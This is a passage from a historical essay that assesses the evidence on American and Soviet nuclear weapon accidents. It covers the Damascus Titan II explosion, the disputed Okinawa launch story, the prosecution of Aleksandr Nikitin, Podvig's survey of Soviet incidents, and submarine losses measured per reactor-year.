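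Sergeant Jeff Kennedy and Senior Airman David Livingston went into the missile complex and came back out. According to Kennedy, they were then ordered to go back down and turn on an exhaust fan, and Livingston went. The missile exploded, and Livingston died that day. Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Titan II Missile Explosion (1980)* gives a different account, in which both men had just sat down on the edge of the entrance when the missile exploded. The difference matters because a fan could have ignited the vapour, in which case the order to turn it on may have caused the explosion. Kennedy was there, but he resented how the Air Force had treated him. In the film, Holder's remark that the explosion came "within seconds" directly follows Kennedy's account, but the editing makes it hard to tell what Holder was timing it from.

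Some of the testimony is reassuring. Robert Peurifoy, then director of weapon development at Sandia, flew to the site afraid that the warhead might be armed. After he landed, he learned that it had no power source and that the risk of a nuclear explosion was close to zero. Peurifoy was a critic of the stockpile's safety, so his agreement makes the official assurance somewhat more credible.

The Air Force was most secretive about whether the missile had a warhead at all. Its officers could neither confirm nor deny it. Moser, who thought the policy ridiculous, recalls that his vice commander gave this answer even to Vice President Walter Mondale, who was in Arkansas that night. Local people found out in other ways:

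- During the evening, an airman who worked on the Titans telephoned a man in Little Rock, who passed on a warning that the missile might explode.
- Carl Stobaugh, a county sheriff, learned from military radio that the blast had thrown the warhead several hundred feet, as NZPA-AP's *N-warhead blown clear* reported at the time.
- A radio hobbyist taped the same kind of traffic and gave the cassette to a television journalist in a café, without giving his name. KUAF's *Revisiting the 1980 Damascus Titan II Missile Disaster 45 years later* (2025) includes part of the tape, on which a man at the site worries about an aircraft taking pictures and asks whether to cover something in the ditch with a tarpaulin.

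Of these people, only the airman on the telephone comes close to being a whistleblower. Defense Department officials soon confirmed the warhead's presence themselves, while the Strategic Air Command still refused to, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *No danger from Titan warhead seen by US Defense Department*. The newspaper also describes the 125 Titan mishaps as leaks, whereas the Center for Defense Information called them accidents. A congressional inquiry found the Titan II programme essentially reliable but recommended changing the policy on confirming the presence of warheads.

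The Air Force publicly blamed human error. Its secretary called the Titan "a perfectly safe system to operate", according to The American Scholar's *On the Brink*. The Air Force formally punished Powell for using the ratchet and reprimanded Kennedy for entering the silo alone earlier that night. In a passage quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Eric Schlosser’s ‘Command and Control’ probes the safety of nukes* (2013), Schlosser argues that blaming "the people at the bottom" protected those at the top.

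Neither man's punishment was for talking. Greg Devlin, however, says that every senior officer on the base seemed angry with him after he complained on local television about how the Air Force was treating him. The blast had burned him and shattered his ankle, and he says a colonel refused to let him wear a gym shoe on the injured foot. In May 1981 he and Kennedy were among six men who received medals for heroism.

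### Engineers and unrecorded arming errors

Peurifoy and his colleague William Stevens, whose censored history of Sandia's safety work came up earlier, were also important sources for Schlosser. Sandia's accident studies had persuaded them that thousands of American weapons might not be safe in a fire. Heat could melt the solder on a circuit board, for example, and let electricity bypass a safety device.

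The engineers worked through official channels and did not leak the problem. *Case study*, a history of their campaign posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that more than 5,000 people attended their briefings on burned circuit boards between 1975 and 1990. In April 1989 Peurifoy, by then a vice president of Sandia, described the problem to Senator John Glenn, who happened to be visiting. Schlosser credits this conversation with getting action on safety. In Nextgov's *Q&A*, he says that the engineers could arguably have become whistleblowers by going to a newspaper. They spoke freely to him many years later.

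Weapons scientists also told Schlosser about mistakes that, he believes, nobody reported. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, saw handlers unload a Mark 7 atomic bomb from an aircraft during his visit to a NATO base in 1960. They pulled out its arming wires, which started the arming sequence. A weapons designer whom Schlosser does not name described how technicians at a Florida air base accidentally charged a bomb's X-unit, leaving it ready to fire the detonators, and were terrified that the bomb would go off. Schlosser told Drollette that some older weapons in this state could have detonated if dropped six or seven feet.

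Both stories are plausible, because the 1967 technical letter records similar mistakes, such as the one with the arming wires of a training bomb. Agnew's account is better evidence because he was an expert describing what he had seen himself. The Florida story is anonymous, and Schlosser does not say whether the designer was present.

Good testimony of this kind can establish that an event happened, but not how often. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many times crews unloaded these bombs and how many of the people who saw a mistake spoke to a journalist. Agnew's story may not add to the total, because the Mark 7 incident he described could be one of the undated mishaps already in the technical letter. Schlosser says there were "hundreds of serious incidents, if not thousands", but the documents he obtained support "hundreds" far better than these two stories support "thousands".

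### Memory and exaggeration

In December 1964, a warhead fell down a missile silo in South Dakota. The public learned about the accident years later from a government report, and a former maintenance man named Hicks then added what he remembered. According to his account, reposted on RallyPoint, another airman had caused a short circuit with a screwdriver. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fifty-Three Years Ago, Minuteman I Disaster Averted* describes how Hicks went down in a metal cage to cut the missile's electrical connections and suggested lifting the warhead out in a cargo net. The best check on a witness is a document written at the time, and Associated Press (2017) could compare Hicks's memories with an Air Force report on the accident, although censors had removed many of the names. The report gave the cause as "personnel error", which is consistent with his account.

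Other stories, such as John Bordne's, have no such support. Bordne was an airman at a nuclear missile site on Okinawa during the Cuban missile crisis. He says that in the early hours of 28 October 1962 his crew received a coded order to launch their four Mace missiles. In his account, the captain refused because he saw that only one of the four targets was in the Soviet Union. When a lieutenant at another site went ahead with the launch, the captain sent two men with pistols to stop him. The captain then asked headquarters to confirm or withdraw the order, and a nervous major withdrew it.

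Kyodo News' *U.S. Veterans Reveal 1962 Nuclear Close Call Dodged in Okinawa* presented the incident as the testimony of several veterans. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Okinawa missiles of October* (2015) more cautiously said that the story would be terrifying "if borne out as true". Both relied mainly on Bordne, who says that the Air Force gave him permission to speak, which would make him an authorised source rather than a whistleblower.

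The story looked weaker once reporters found other men from the squadron. Six airmen who had served at the Okinawa sites disputed it in *Stars and Stripes*' *Cold War missileers refute Okinawa near launch*. The Kyodo reporter had relied on an unnamed member of Bordne's crew for confirmation. *Stars and Stripes* identified this man, who said he had been in the power room and had never heard of a launch order until Bordne told him about it, a year or less before. He therefore could not independently confirm Bordne's story.

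The account also seems to have grown. George Mindling, a former Mace technician, corresponded with Bordne in 2006 and 2007 while writing a history of the missiles. He left out the launch order because he could not corroborate it. Mindling (2025) writes in *Near Nuclear Launch* that the earlier version did not include the men with pistols. A launch officer who served on Okinawa from 1965 told him that crews had no launch keys and did not know their targets, though procedures may have changed after 1962. Mindling suspects that something unusual happened that night and that the account became exaggerated as memory faded.

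That seems the most likely explanation, but the denials are not conclusive either. Most of these men were not in the room with Bordne, and missile veterans can be protective of their profession. The Association of Air Force Missileers, for example, objected that an article by a former operator about near misses "challenged the integrity" of serving crews. Air Force historians found no record of the order, but the political scientist Scott Sagan pointed out to *Stars and Stripes* that this would not settle the matter, because units sometimes cover up embarrassing events.

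People who were close to an accident can still describe it inaccurately. A commenter on the Encyclopedia of Arkansas entry on Damascus says that he recovered the warhead and that it had broken open, and he gives its yield as 50 megatons instead of 9. He also says that the Air Force discharged him on 18 September 1980, the day before the explosion. A former Titan instructor remembers that the silo door landed almost four miles away, but the entry puts it about 600 feet away.

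People are also more likely to retell dramatic events. Schlosser began his research because former missile officers told him about the Damascus accident around 2000, and he could not stop thinking about it. Nobody is likely to keep telling a story about a bomb that fell off a trailer and was dented. In a country whose files are closed, such minor mishaps may leave no trace, so a record based on memories will over-represent disasters.

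### The prosecution of Aleksandr Nikitin

For most of the Soviet period, a witness to a nuclear accident could not publish at home. The biologist Zhores Medvedev revealed the 1957 explosion at the Mayak plutonium works only after he went into exile in Britain. Censorship loosened in the late 1980s, and a new press law abolished it in August 1990. Retired officers then began to publish memoirs and histories. In 1997, the retired submariner Igor Kurdin and two American co-authors published *Hostile Waters*, about the loss of the missile submarine K-219. These officers were writing about a state that no longer existed, so they were not whistleblowers, but they could not be sure that the new freedom would last.

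In February 1995 Nikitin, a retired naval captain, joined a project on radioactive contamination from Russia's Northern Fleet run by Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group. According to Grist, he co-wrote two chapters of the report, which dealt with the hazards of nuclear submarines and not specifically with their weapons. On 5 October 1995 the Federal Security Service (FSB) searched Bellona's office in Murmansk, seized the draft and opened a treason case. The FSB alleged that the draft contained official secrets about accidents on nuclear submarines.

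The FSB arrested Nikitin in February 1996 and held him for ten months, according to *Prosecution’s actions arbitrary and abusive* (Gauslaa, 2004), a case history published by Bellona. Amnesty International UK's *Supreme Court dismisses Prosecutor General's appeal against acquittal of Aleksandr Nikitin* puts his detention at nearly two years, but Bellona's figure fits the dates of his arrest and his release that December. Amnesty also counted eight successive indictments.

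The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Nikitin v. Russia* (2004) describes the prosecution that followed. Nikitin went on trial in St Petersburg on 20 October 1998 for treason through espionage and aggravated disclosure of an official secret. Nine days later the trial court sent the case back because the indictment was too vague. It found that the prosecutors had not settled whether the report contained any secrets, and told them to examine whether he could have taken his information from public sources. The trial resumed in November 1999, and on 29 December the court acquitted him of every charge because the prosecution had relied on secret and retroactive decrees. The Supreme Court upheld the acquittal on 17 April 2000. The Procurator General tried to reopen the case, but the Supreme Court's Presidium rejected his request on 13 September 2000, almost five years after the search.

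Nikitin had also complained to the European Court. In July 2004 the court called the Procurator General's last appeal "arbitrary and abusive" but found no violation of Nikitin's rights, because the appeal had failed.

Nikitin was not a whistleblower in the strict sense either. He had left the navy, he was working openly for a campaign group, and the courts never found that he had revealed a secret. His acquittal shows that Russian judges could resist the security service at that time, but it gave other authors only limited reassurance. The journalist Grigory Pasko received a four-year sentence for treason on charges that Bellona (2002) describes as quite similar.

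### Risks and protections in the two countries

American witnesses risked their careers, while Nikitin faced prison for treason. American law gave insiders limited protection. Congress passed a Military Whistleblower Protection Act only in 1988, eight years after Damascus, and it protects service members who go to Congress or an inspector general, but not those who go to a television station. American law also punishes people who disclose classified weapon designs. But Americans could find out roughly what the law prohibited, whereas only people in the Russian government could read the decrees used against Nikitin. Secret rules like these can discourage people from publishing even information that is legal and already public.

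Americans who knew about an accident also had outlets for the story. Local television reported the Damascus explosion within hours, and Schlosser could publish what retired engineers told him. He had the secret memorandum on the Goldsboro crash for three years before he gave it to *The Guardian*. Until then, he told Hertsgaard in *Q&A*, only he, his fact-checker and the government's censor had seen it. Russian authors had similar opportunities in the 1990s, but these have since narrowed. Russia left the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022, so a new defendant could not take a case like Nikitin's to the Strasbourg court. In April 2023 the Russian authorities declared Bellona an "undesirable" organisation, which makes it an offence to take part in its work.

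Americans have sued to obtain accident records, whereas Nikitin was in court as a defendant. His case led Russia's Constitutional Court in 2002 to restrict the reopening of acquittals, but it did not open any naval files.

In the United States, testimony mostly adds detail to accidents already on the official list, such as Damascus. In Russia it provides much of the list itself, so the number of known accidents depends heavily on which veterans chose to write. Survivors of a submarine's loss had a well-known event to describe and shipmates who could support their accounts, while a weapons handler who had once armed a bomb by mistake had less reason to speak and perhaps no other witness.

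American stories are also easier to check. In 2015 the National Security Archive asked the Air Force for the full histories of the Okinawa missile units. Its analyst expected that the request could take up to eight years. Podvig has no similar procedure for checking the two loading accidents he had to leave out of his paper.

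## What Soviet and Russian sources reveal about weapon accidents

Historians of Soviet weapon accidents work mainly from what retired officers and weapons scientists have chosen to publish. This literature covers how the armed forces organised and commanded their nuclear weapons well, but contains much less about accidents. Podvig's 2025 paper is the fullest survey of the accidents that appear in this literature. Apart from submarines lost at sea, he describes three explosions of nuclear-armed missiles, a fire on a submarine that may have had warheads on board, and a bomber that landed with a live bomb after an abandoned test.

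### Histories, memoirs and private papers

In Soviet times the 12th Main Directorate (12th GUMO) was "effectively invisible to public view", according to the Federation of American Scientists' profile *12th Main Directorate*. The first volume of a semi-official history of the directorate, *Born of the Atomic Era*, came out in 2007. Podvig cites it for how the directorate developed. On accidents, he says only that it records none involving non-strategic weapons, meaning shorter-range weapons such as artillery shells and tactical bombs.

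Historians of other Soviet services have written about embarrassing mistakes. In January 1978 the commander of a warning radar in the Far East, demonstrating the system to a visiting party official, ran its computer in training mode without telling his superiors. An alarm about a Chinese missile attack reached the General Staff, and the army command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the imaginary missiles were due to land. Podvig took this story from a 2003 history of Russia's missile and space defences. His information about the commission on the 1983 false alarm comes from articles that Yury Votintsev, a retired general, published in a military history journal in 1993. Both stories end well, with officers recognising a false alarm in time, and an author would find it harder to write that way about a burning warhead.

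Valery Yarynich's *C3: Nuclear Command, Control, Cooperation* (2003) explains in detail how a launch order would reach the missiles. Yarynich was a retired missile officer, and the Center for Defense Information published his book in Washington. The book also describes a malfunction in the mid-1970s that sent about thirty command centres an order to go on combat alert, which only one of them obeyed. This is valuable evidence about command, but the malfunction did not damage any weapon.

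The weapons laboratories have their own histories. For example, *Без права на ошибку* ("No Right to Make a Mistake"; Kapustin, Voronov and Golubev, 2015) is a history of a test department at Snezhinsk, in the Urals, and is compiled from the memories of people who took part in nuclear tests.

Official papers from the time are much rarer. The best-known private collection abroad belonged to Vitalii Kataev, an engineer who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry from 1974 to 1990. It contains copies of official documents and notes taken at the time, according to Podvig in *The Kataev Archive* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009). The Hoover Institution's *Register of the Vitalii Leonidovich Kataev papers* lists 20 boxes of material from 1966 to 2001. Anyone can reserve them, according to the Online Archive of California.

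Kataev's papers deal with military policy, the defence industry, nuclear weapons and arms negotiations. Podvig, for example, uses them for a military estimate that only about 15 percent of mobile missile launchers would survive an attack, but cites nothing from them about weapon accidents. Kataev worked on weapons programmes and arms control, so he may never have received accident reports. Published document collections have a similar focus. The University of Maryland's *Soviet Nuclear History*, an online collection of papers from the 1940s to the 1980s, concentrates on weapons development and treaties.

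Podvig's section on weapon accidents has only seven footnotes. Two cite posts on his own website. The others cite an international report on fissile materials, a newspaper article, an article in a defence weekly, an interview he conducted in 2002 and the 12th GUMO history. None cites an official document written at the time of an accident.

### Access to the archives since 1990

Before the Soviet collapse, Western historians of the Soviet bomb had little to read. In *CWIHP Bulletin 4*, from the Cold War International History Project in Washington, the historian David Holloway could name only three books and two of his own papers from 1978–79. By the time he wrote, archivists in the United States and the former Soviet republics had begun to work together.

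The opening mostly helped people who studied how the Soviet Union built and tested the bomb. Within a year of the collapse, Russian weapons scientists agreed to write a history of Soviet nuclear testing for the United States, a project led by the physicist Alexander Chernyshev. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Paid Russian Scientists to Write Soviet Arms History*, they produced a 2,000-page account of 715 tests over 41 years, and both governments kept it secret. In *Интервью с А.К. Чернышевым* (2023), published by the PIR Center, a Moscow research institute, Chernyshev was asked about the first tests and pointed to declassified films and to eyewitness memoirs from the 1990s, mostly by military men.

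In February 1995 President Boris Yeltsin ordered the publication of secret papers on the early nuclear programme, but only those dated up to 1954 (Los Angeles Times, *Yeltsin Orders Publication of Atomic Bomb Papers*, 1995). Every weapon accident in Podvig's survey happened after 1954.

Russia's Law on State Secrets, passed in 1993, is ambiguous about weapon accidents. It allows officials to classify information about the design, production and storage of nuclear munitions, but forbids them to classify emergencies and disasters that threaten people's safety or health. Secrecy should normally last no more than 30 years, although a government commission can extend it in exceptional cases. Under the normal limit, secrecy for papers on a 1967 accident should have ended in 1997. Nikitin's prosecution had shown that an author who relied on the exemption for disasters still took a risk.

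The 12th GUMO also treats secrecy as a safety measure. In a 2011 journal article, *Обеспечение безопасности ядерного оружия* ("Ensuring the Safety of Nuclear Weapons"), Vladimir Verkhovtsev, who commanded the directorate until 2010, listed four long-standing principles for preventing unauthorised use. They were strict secrecy, divided functions, limited access and checks on everything. An organisation that holds this view is unlikely to publish its accident reports voluntarily, even when the law would allow it.

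New material seems to have stopped appearing well before the war in Ukraine. None of the Russian publications that Podvig cites for Soviet-era weapon accidents is more recent than 2008. Access was no better in 2026. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired that February, and FAS's *The Aftermath* warned that there could be fewer transparency mechanisms. The treaty did not cover accidents, so its expiry did not close any accident files, and the two governments had already stopped exchanging data under it in 2023.

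### Missile explosions in silos and in port

In 1967 two UR-100 intercontinental missiles exploded in their silos, one in a division near Perm and the other near Krasnoyarsk. The Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated Soviet land-based missiles, were deploying the UR-100 very quickly. On 5 August a missile's engines ignited in its silo near Krasnoyarsk, where the regiment had been on combat duty for only nine months. The explosion killed 13 people, compared with one at Damascus, Arkansas. Podvig classes both explosions as accidents with nuclear-armed missiles but does not explain what happened to the warheads or whether there was any contamination.

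The Rocket Forces later set up continuous monitoring of missiles on duty. According to "Safety Is Guaranteed", a 2008 article by Vitaly Linnik in a Russian defence weekly, the two explosions were the only ones of their kind. Podvig treats the article as an official account. It is good evidence that the explosions happened, since an official source had little reason to invent them, but weaker evidence that there were no others. Someone defending the missiles' safety would be more willing to mention accidents from their first months in service than later ones.

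The third explosion, at Vilyuchinsk, threw a warhead into the bay. A human error during loading ruptured the fuel tanks of an R-29 missile, and the fuel caught fire. The navy recovered the warhead undamaged. Podvig's only source is "On the Brink of Catastrophe", a newspaper article by V. V. Korotkikh from July 2008. The article was written three decades after the accident and there is no report to check it against, so it could be wrong about the cause or the condition of the warhead.

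The date could also be wrong. Podvig first gave 1977, with a reference, and a year later gave 1976. The year 1977 seems the better choice because of the reference, although 1976 could be a correction. Testimony of this sort can easily be off by a year. *Uncovering Soviet Disasters* (Oberg 1986) describes an émigré who remembered a submarine catching fire in the Indian Ocean in 1977 and being towed home. The émigré thought the foreign press had covered it widely, but Oberg found no such reports from that year, only one from October 1978 about a submarine under tow in the Sea of Japan. A researcher who collected two versions of one accident with different years could easily count it twice.

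### The bomber that landed with its bomb

In November 1955 a Tu-16 bomber took off to test the RDS-37, the first Soviet two-stage thermonuclear bomb. The weather forced the crew to abandon the test and land with the bomb still on board. Podvig thinks this may be the only time a Soviet or Russian aircraft has landed with a nuclear weapon.

He mentions the landing in his paper without a footnote. The story probably comes from the 1990s memoirs that Chernyshev described. The memoirists knew the tests at first hand, but they were writing about 40 years later, and people tend to make a frightening landing more dramatic as they retell it. Chernyshev's secret history of Soviet testing might help verify the story if either government released it.

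The landing would probably not count as an accident under the American definition of 1981, because nothing burned, leaked or went missing. American bombers routinely landed with nuclear weapons in the 1960s.

### The fire on the Yekaterinburg

On 29 December 2011 the missile submarine Yekaterinburg caught fire in a dry dock near Murmansk. Welding sparks started the fire, which spread to the rubber coating on the hull. The fire injured 19 people and was visible from several kilometres away. There are photographs of the fire, and several officials have talked about it, but it is still unclear whether the submarine had nuclear warheads on board.

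The authorities at first said that the navy had unloaded all nuclear weapons well before the fire, according to The Moscow Times' *Rogozin Addresses Fire on Sub* (2012). In February 2012 the Russian magazine *Vlast* quoted naval sources who said that the submarine had been carrying 16 R-29 missiles with four warheads each. *Vlast* also reported that the damaged submarine had sailed to the navy's weapons store straight after the fire, which The Moscow Times called an unusual trip for a vessel supposedly carrying no weapons. The trip is good evidence that weapons were on board, but it doesn't show whether they included nuclear warheads, since the navy would have wanted to unload the missiles and torpedoes either way.

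Dmitry Rogozin, the deputy prime minister responsible for the defence industry, hinted that same month that the submarine had been armed. In 2018 he told the newspaper *Kommersant* more explicitly that the crew had not unloaded their ammunition before the repair, and that torpedoes and "regular ballistic missiles" had been on board. Many Russian outlets took this as confirmation of nuclear warheads. PONARS Eurasia, an academic network, did the same in its headline when it republished an American magazine story about the interview, although the story's quotations from Rogozin did not mention warheads.

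The Northern Fleet then denied that the missiles had been carrying warheads. Bellona's *Russian official’s offhand remark about nuclear submarine fire ignites fresh speculation* (2018) suggests this may have been the first direct denial. The denial is hard to reconcile with the early assurance that all nuclear weapons had been unloaded. Nikitin, by then working for Bellona, tended to believe the navy but admitted he was not sure. He said submarines carry warheads only in wartime or on patrol, and that entering a repair yard with them would be a serious violation of naval rules.

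Earlier practice makes Nikitin's argument less convincing. Tereshkin (2000) reported for Bellona itself that in 1983 the navy took the submarine K-429 in for maintenance with its nuclear weapons still on board. Podvig thinks the Yekaterinburg may have had all 64 warheads on board. The missiles were almost certainly there, because Rogozin had no reason to make up an embarrassing detail. The case for warheads is plausible, but it depends on unnamed naval sources and on the claim that the submarine was about to leave on patrol, which other observers dispute.

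The Soviet navy had many fires and other accidents in port, and Podvig often cannot tell whether nuclear weapons were involved. A publicly known fire may therefore be missing from a list of nuclear weapon accidents because nobody has confirmed what was on board.

### A denial from the 12th GUMO's former commander

Podvig has found no account of any accident with a non-strategic weapon. He attributes this partly to nuclear weapons being kept separate from the rest of the armed forces. Crews had to move very large numbers of these weapons between storage sites, which is risky, but they mostly used railways, under a dedicated branch of the military that put safety first.

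The absence of such accidents from the 12th GUMO's history would be strong evidence if its authors had been free to report them. Verkhovtsev's article gives some reason to doubt that they were. He writes that in the whole history of Soviet and Russian nuclear weapons there have been no accidents with nuclear munitions, no cases in which personnel put a munition out of action, and no other emergencies. He offers this as proof that the directorate's system works.

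Taken literally, the statement is false. Three nuclear-armed submarines had sunk, and Soviet officials had publicly acknowledged at least one of the losses in 1986. The statement also conflicts with the official account of the two silo explosions, published three years earlier. Verkhovtsev may have meant only warheads in the directorate's own custody. The 12th GUMO handed warheads over to missile crews once the weapons were installed in silos, and to naval crews once they were on a ship, so he could have regarded later accidents as belonging to the other services. The claim might be true in that sense, but it would cover only the safest part of a weapon's life. Even then, the Vilyuchinsk accident might contradict it, because the missile was still being loaded and the handover may not have taken place.

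Most of the article is about procedure. At least three people must take part in any work on a warhead, and each step has to follow written instructions. The vehicles protect their cargo against fire, gunshots and overturning, and everyone who works with the weapons takes a polygraph test. Verkhovtsev also describes emergency teams with special equipment for damaged warheads, and research into how to take such warheads apart safely. Any careful organisation would make these preparations, so they do not prove that accidents happened. But the article gives outsiders no way to check how well people followed the rules. *Soviet nuclear support troops (“mute” troops) and exercise "Uranium-6"*, a history posted on a Russian website, is less flattering. It describes both competence and carelessness in the directorate's units, which secrecy hid from other troops.

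Because a former commander publicly denies any accident, the directorate's silence about non-strategic weapons is much weaker evidence that they had none. The silence would be stronger evidence if the same semi-official history gave a frank account of the warhead at Vilyuchinsk.

### Are the most serious accidents known?

Podvig has a "fairly high level of confidence" that the most serious incidents are known. Because almost no documents are available, that confidence needs support from other evidence.

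Most of his reasons concern operating practice, such as the absence of armed bomber patrols and the late fitting of warheads to missiles in silos. Crews also removed the warheads from some ageing UR-100s that engineers were keeping in silos to study their lifespan. These are good reasons to expect fewer serious accidents, and there can be few hidden accidents if few happened. However, they support low exposure or a low accident rate, and do not show that the recording probability was high.

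Podvig's best evidence on that point is the withdrawal of thousands of non-strategic weapons from Eastern Europe and then from the non-Russian republics around the time of the Soviet collapse. He finds it remarkable that this apparently happened without an incident, amid political turmoil and with very little money. An accident was also most likely to become public in this period, because censorship had ended and many potential witnesses soon lived in countries where Russian secrecy law did not apply. A serious accident during the withdrawal could still have stayed secret, but it would have been much harder to hide than one in 1967.

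Accidents that kill people are also harder to keep secret. In the autumn of 1960 a missile exploded at a Soviet test site. By December an Italian news agency had reported that a rocket explosion had killed 100 people, and *The New York Times* picked up the story, according to *The Space Review*. In 1965 the CIA judged the reports of the disaster broadly accurate. The episode supports Podvig's view for accidents on that scale.

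The two silo explosions are a harder test. They involved nuclear-armed missiles, and one killed 13 people, so they surely belong among the most serious Soviet accidents. Yet the official account that Podvig cites came out 41 years later, in July 2008. His source for the Vilyuchinsk explosion appeared the same month. Earlier accounts may exist, but a historian relying on Podvig's sources in June 2008 would have known of none of the three explosions, and could have been just as confident that the list was nearly complete.

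Émigrés reported accidents that are not in his survey. Oberg collected several of their accounts from CIA interviews. In one account, from about October 1976, a fire in the missile compartment of a nuclear submarine in the Atlantic killed three men. In another, from December 1972, radiation leaked into a compartment where a submarine stored nuclear torpedoes. The crew sealed the compartment with men inside and passed them food through a small opening. Several men died, and most of the crew had some form of radiation sickness.

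The 1972 story is probably not accurate, at least as an account of a weapon accident. If it were, the accident would be one of the worst involving a Soviet weapon. Plutonium from a damaged warhead is dangerous mainly when inhaled and would not quickly make most of a crew ill, whereas a reactor leak could. The story also resembles the fire on the missile submarine K-19 in February 1972, which trapped a dozen men in a torpedo compartment for more than three weeks. The émigré may have combined two events. Oberg warns that such reports are hearsay and need to be judged case by case. The 1976 fire is more believable, but there is no way to tell whether it damaged or threatened a warhead.

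The two loading accidents that Podvig left out of his paper are more damaging to his claim, because he takes them seriously enough to mention elsewhere. The accidental launch of a torpedo or cruise missile across a bay would be serious if the weapon had a nuclear warhead. The crane fire apparently happened when Russian authors were freest, yet none of them seems to have written about it.

Some evidence may also be permanently lost. In August 1985 the submarine K-431 had a reactor accident at a dockyard near Vladivostok, the largest nuclear accident in the Soviet navy's history. Specialists who reconstructed its consequences more than 30 years later had only incomplete surviving data. If the records of such a large accident are incomplete, files on a damaged warhead may not have survived at all.

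Podvig is therefore probably right about any accident that killed dozens of people or spread plutonium over an inhabited area, but not necessarily about one in port that only a few sailors saw. Even for the accidents he describes, there is no equivalent of Sandia's reports on Goldsboro. No published source explains which safety devices worked in the warhead that landed in the bay at Vilyuchinsk, or how close it came to detonating.

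## Accidents that other countries could detect

Some accidents become known abroad without help from the country that had them. A submarine that sinks in the open ocean leaves a wreck, and foreign navies may pick up its distress calls or see the rescue ships. Radioactive material can drift across a border. These events allow a matched comparison of the American and Soviet records, limited to accidents that would have become known about equally well whichever country had them.

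Each side also had a motive to publicise the other's mishaps. In August 1949 the American submarine *Cochino* exploded and sank off Norway. According to the *Chronology of Naval Accidents 1945 to 1988*, the Soviet publication *Red Fleet* alleged within a month that the submarine had been spying near Murmansk. In 1950 *Red Fleet* also ridiculed the grounding of the battleship *Missouri* in Chesapeake Bay.

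### Submarines lost at sea

During the Cold War, accidents at sea sank two American and three Soviet nuclear-powered submarines. The Soviet navy also lost K-129, a diesel submarine carrying nuclear missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency lists all six in its *Inventory of accidents and losses at sea involving radioactive material* (2001). The agency asked governments for information several times and sent them a draft to correct, so its entries are better evidence than press reports.

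| Submarine | Lost | Deaths | Nuclear weapons on board | How the loss became known abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS *Thresher* | 10 April 1963, Atlantic | 129 | None listed | The US Navy announced it |
| K-129 | March 1968, Pacific | 98 | Three missiles, two torpedoes | American underwater microphones; newspaper reports in 1975 |
| USS *Scorpion* | 22 May 1968, Atlantic | 99 | Two | The US Navy announced that it was overdue |
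| K-8 | 11 April 1970, Bay of Biscay | 52 | Yes, possibly four | American patrol aircraft saw it in difficulty |
| K-219 | 6 October 1986, Atlantic | 4 | Missiles, number of warheads disputed | Moscow announced the fire before it sank |
| K-278 *Komsomolets* | 7 April 1989, Norwegian Sea | 42 | Two | Rescue at sea and a Soviet announcement |

Other lists give different totals. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *U.S. Navy Non-Combat Submarine Losses and Major Accidents* notes that even the American figure depends on how one counts. An online *List of sunken nuclear submarines* has nine vessels. It leaves out K-129 because that submarine ran on diesel, but includes two Russian losses from after the Cold War and K-27, which the Soviet navy deliberately sank in the Kara Sea because it thought proper disposal too expensive. It also includes K-429, which the navy raised after it sank off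 Kamchatka in 1983.

The Soviet Union therefore lost twice as many of these submarines as the United States, although the published lists of weapon accidents are much longer for the United States. Closed archives that hide many Soviet accidents could explain this reversal, but so could differences in how the two countries operated their weapons. Both navies routinely took nuclear weapons to sea, while only the United States flew armed bombers on patrol. The submarine comparison matches the two countries on both exposure to accidents and access to records, so the reversal alone cannot show which factor matters more.

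The loss of the submarine K-129 shows that a foreign government can detect an accident without the public learning of it. Soviet ships searched the Pacific for the submarine but did not find it. The US Navy located the wreck with the help of recordings from underwater microphones, and in August 1974 the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship built for the CIA, raised the bow section. According to the IAEA, this section contained nuclear warheads. American newspapers revealed the operation early in 1975. Until then, the US government had known more about the wreck than the Soviet navy did for almost seven years, and neither had told the public. When a journalist requested records under FOIA, the CIA would neither confirm nor deny that it had any.

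The Soviet navy had little chance of hiding the later losses. A fire on K-8 destroyed rubber seals in the hull, and the submarine took on water for three days before it sank in a storm. An American patrol aircraft saw the crew on deck trying to rig a tow line, and later aircraft found only oil slicks. K-219 spent three days on the surface after an explosion in its missile compartment. By 2000, other countries could also detect an accident underwater. When the Russian submarine *Kursk* sank in the Barents Sea that August, a Norwegian seismic station recorded two shocks.

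Foreign observers were less reliable on the details. EBSCO, a reference publisher, dates the loss of *Komsomolets* to 11 April 1989 and wrongly places Bear Island, which lies between Norway and Svalbard, in the Baltic. The IAEA gives two dates for the loss of K-129, 6 March and 11 April. The United States also kept some details secret. The US Navy quickly announced that *Scorpion* was missing, but the official accident list of 1981 still omitted all details of what was probably the same event. The IAEA's entry, published 20 years later, lists two nuclear weapons on board.

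Radioactivity did not reveal any of these losses. Surveys near the two American wrecks found only small amounts of cobalt-60 from the reactor cooling systems, and no plutonium from *Scorpion*'s weapons. Even when the reactor of another Soviet submarine, K-192, lost its coolant near Bear Island in June 1989, Norwegian authorities who sampled the water shortly afterwards detected little radioactivity, according to *Accidents in Nuclear Ships* (Ølgaard, 1996).

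### Losses and accidents per reactor-year

Povl Ølgaard, a Danish reactor physicist, estimated that up to 1994 the US Navy had accumulated about 3,600 reactor-years of operation and the Soviet and Russian navy about 7,700. On these figures, the US Navy lost one nuclear-powered submarine per 1,800 reactor-years and the Soviet navy one per 2,570.

The Soviet rate looks better partly because most Soviet submarines had two reactors and American ones usually had one. If every Soviet submarine had had two, the Soviet navy would have lost one per 1,280 years of vessel operation. Some had only one, so the true figure is between 1,280 and 2,570. The American figure falls within that range, so by this measure the two navies lost submarines at about the same rate. With only two losses on one side and three on the other, one more sinking would change the comparison.

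The dates are less favourable to the Soviet navy. Both American losses happened by May 1968. After *Thresher* sank, the US Navy introduced the SUBSAFE programme to check hulls and seawater systems, and it has not lost a submarine certified under the programme. The three nuclear-powered submarines that the Soviet navy lost all sank after 1968, the last of them in 1989.

The two records differ much more on accidents that did not sink the submarine. Ølgaard examined 61 reported events on nuclear ships, 54 of them Soviet or Russian. He discarded 19 of the 54 because the information was too thin or not credible, or because the report duplicated another. He called an accident severe if it sank the vessel, put it out of service, killed more than five people or made the navy replace the reactors.

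| Events up to 1994 | Soviet Union and Russia | United States, Britain and France |
|---|---|---|
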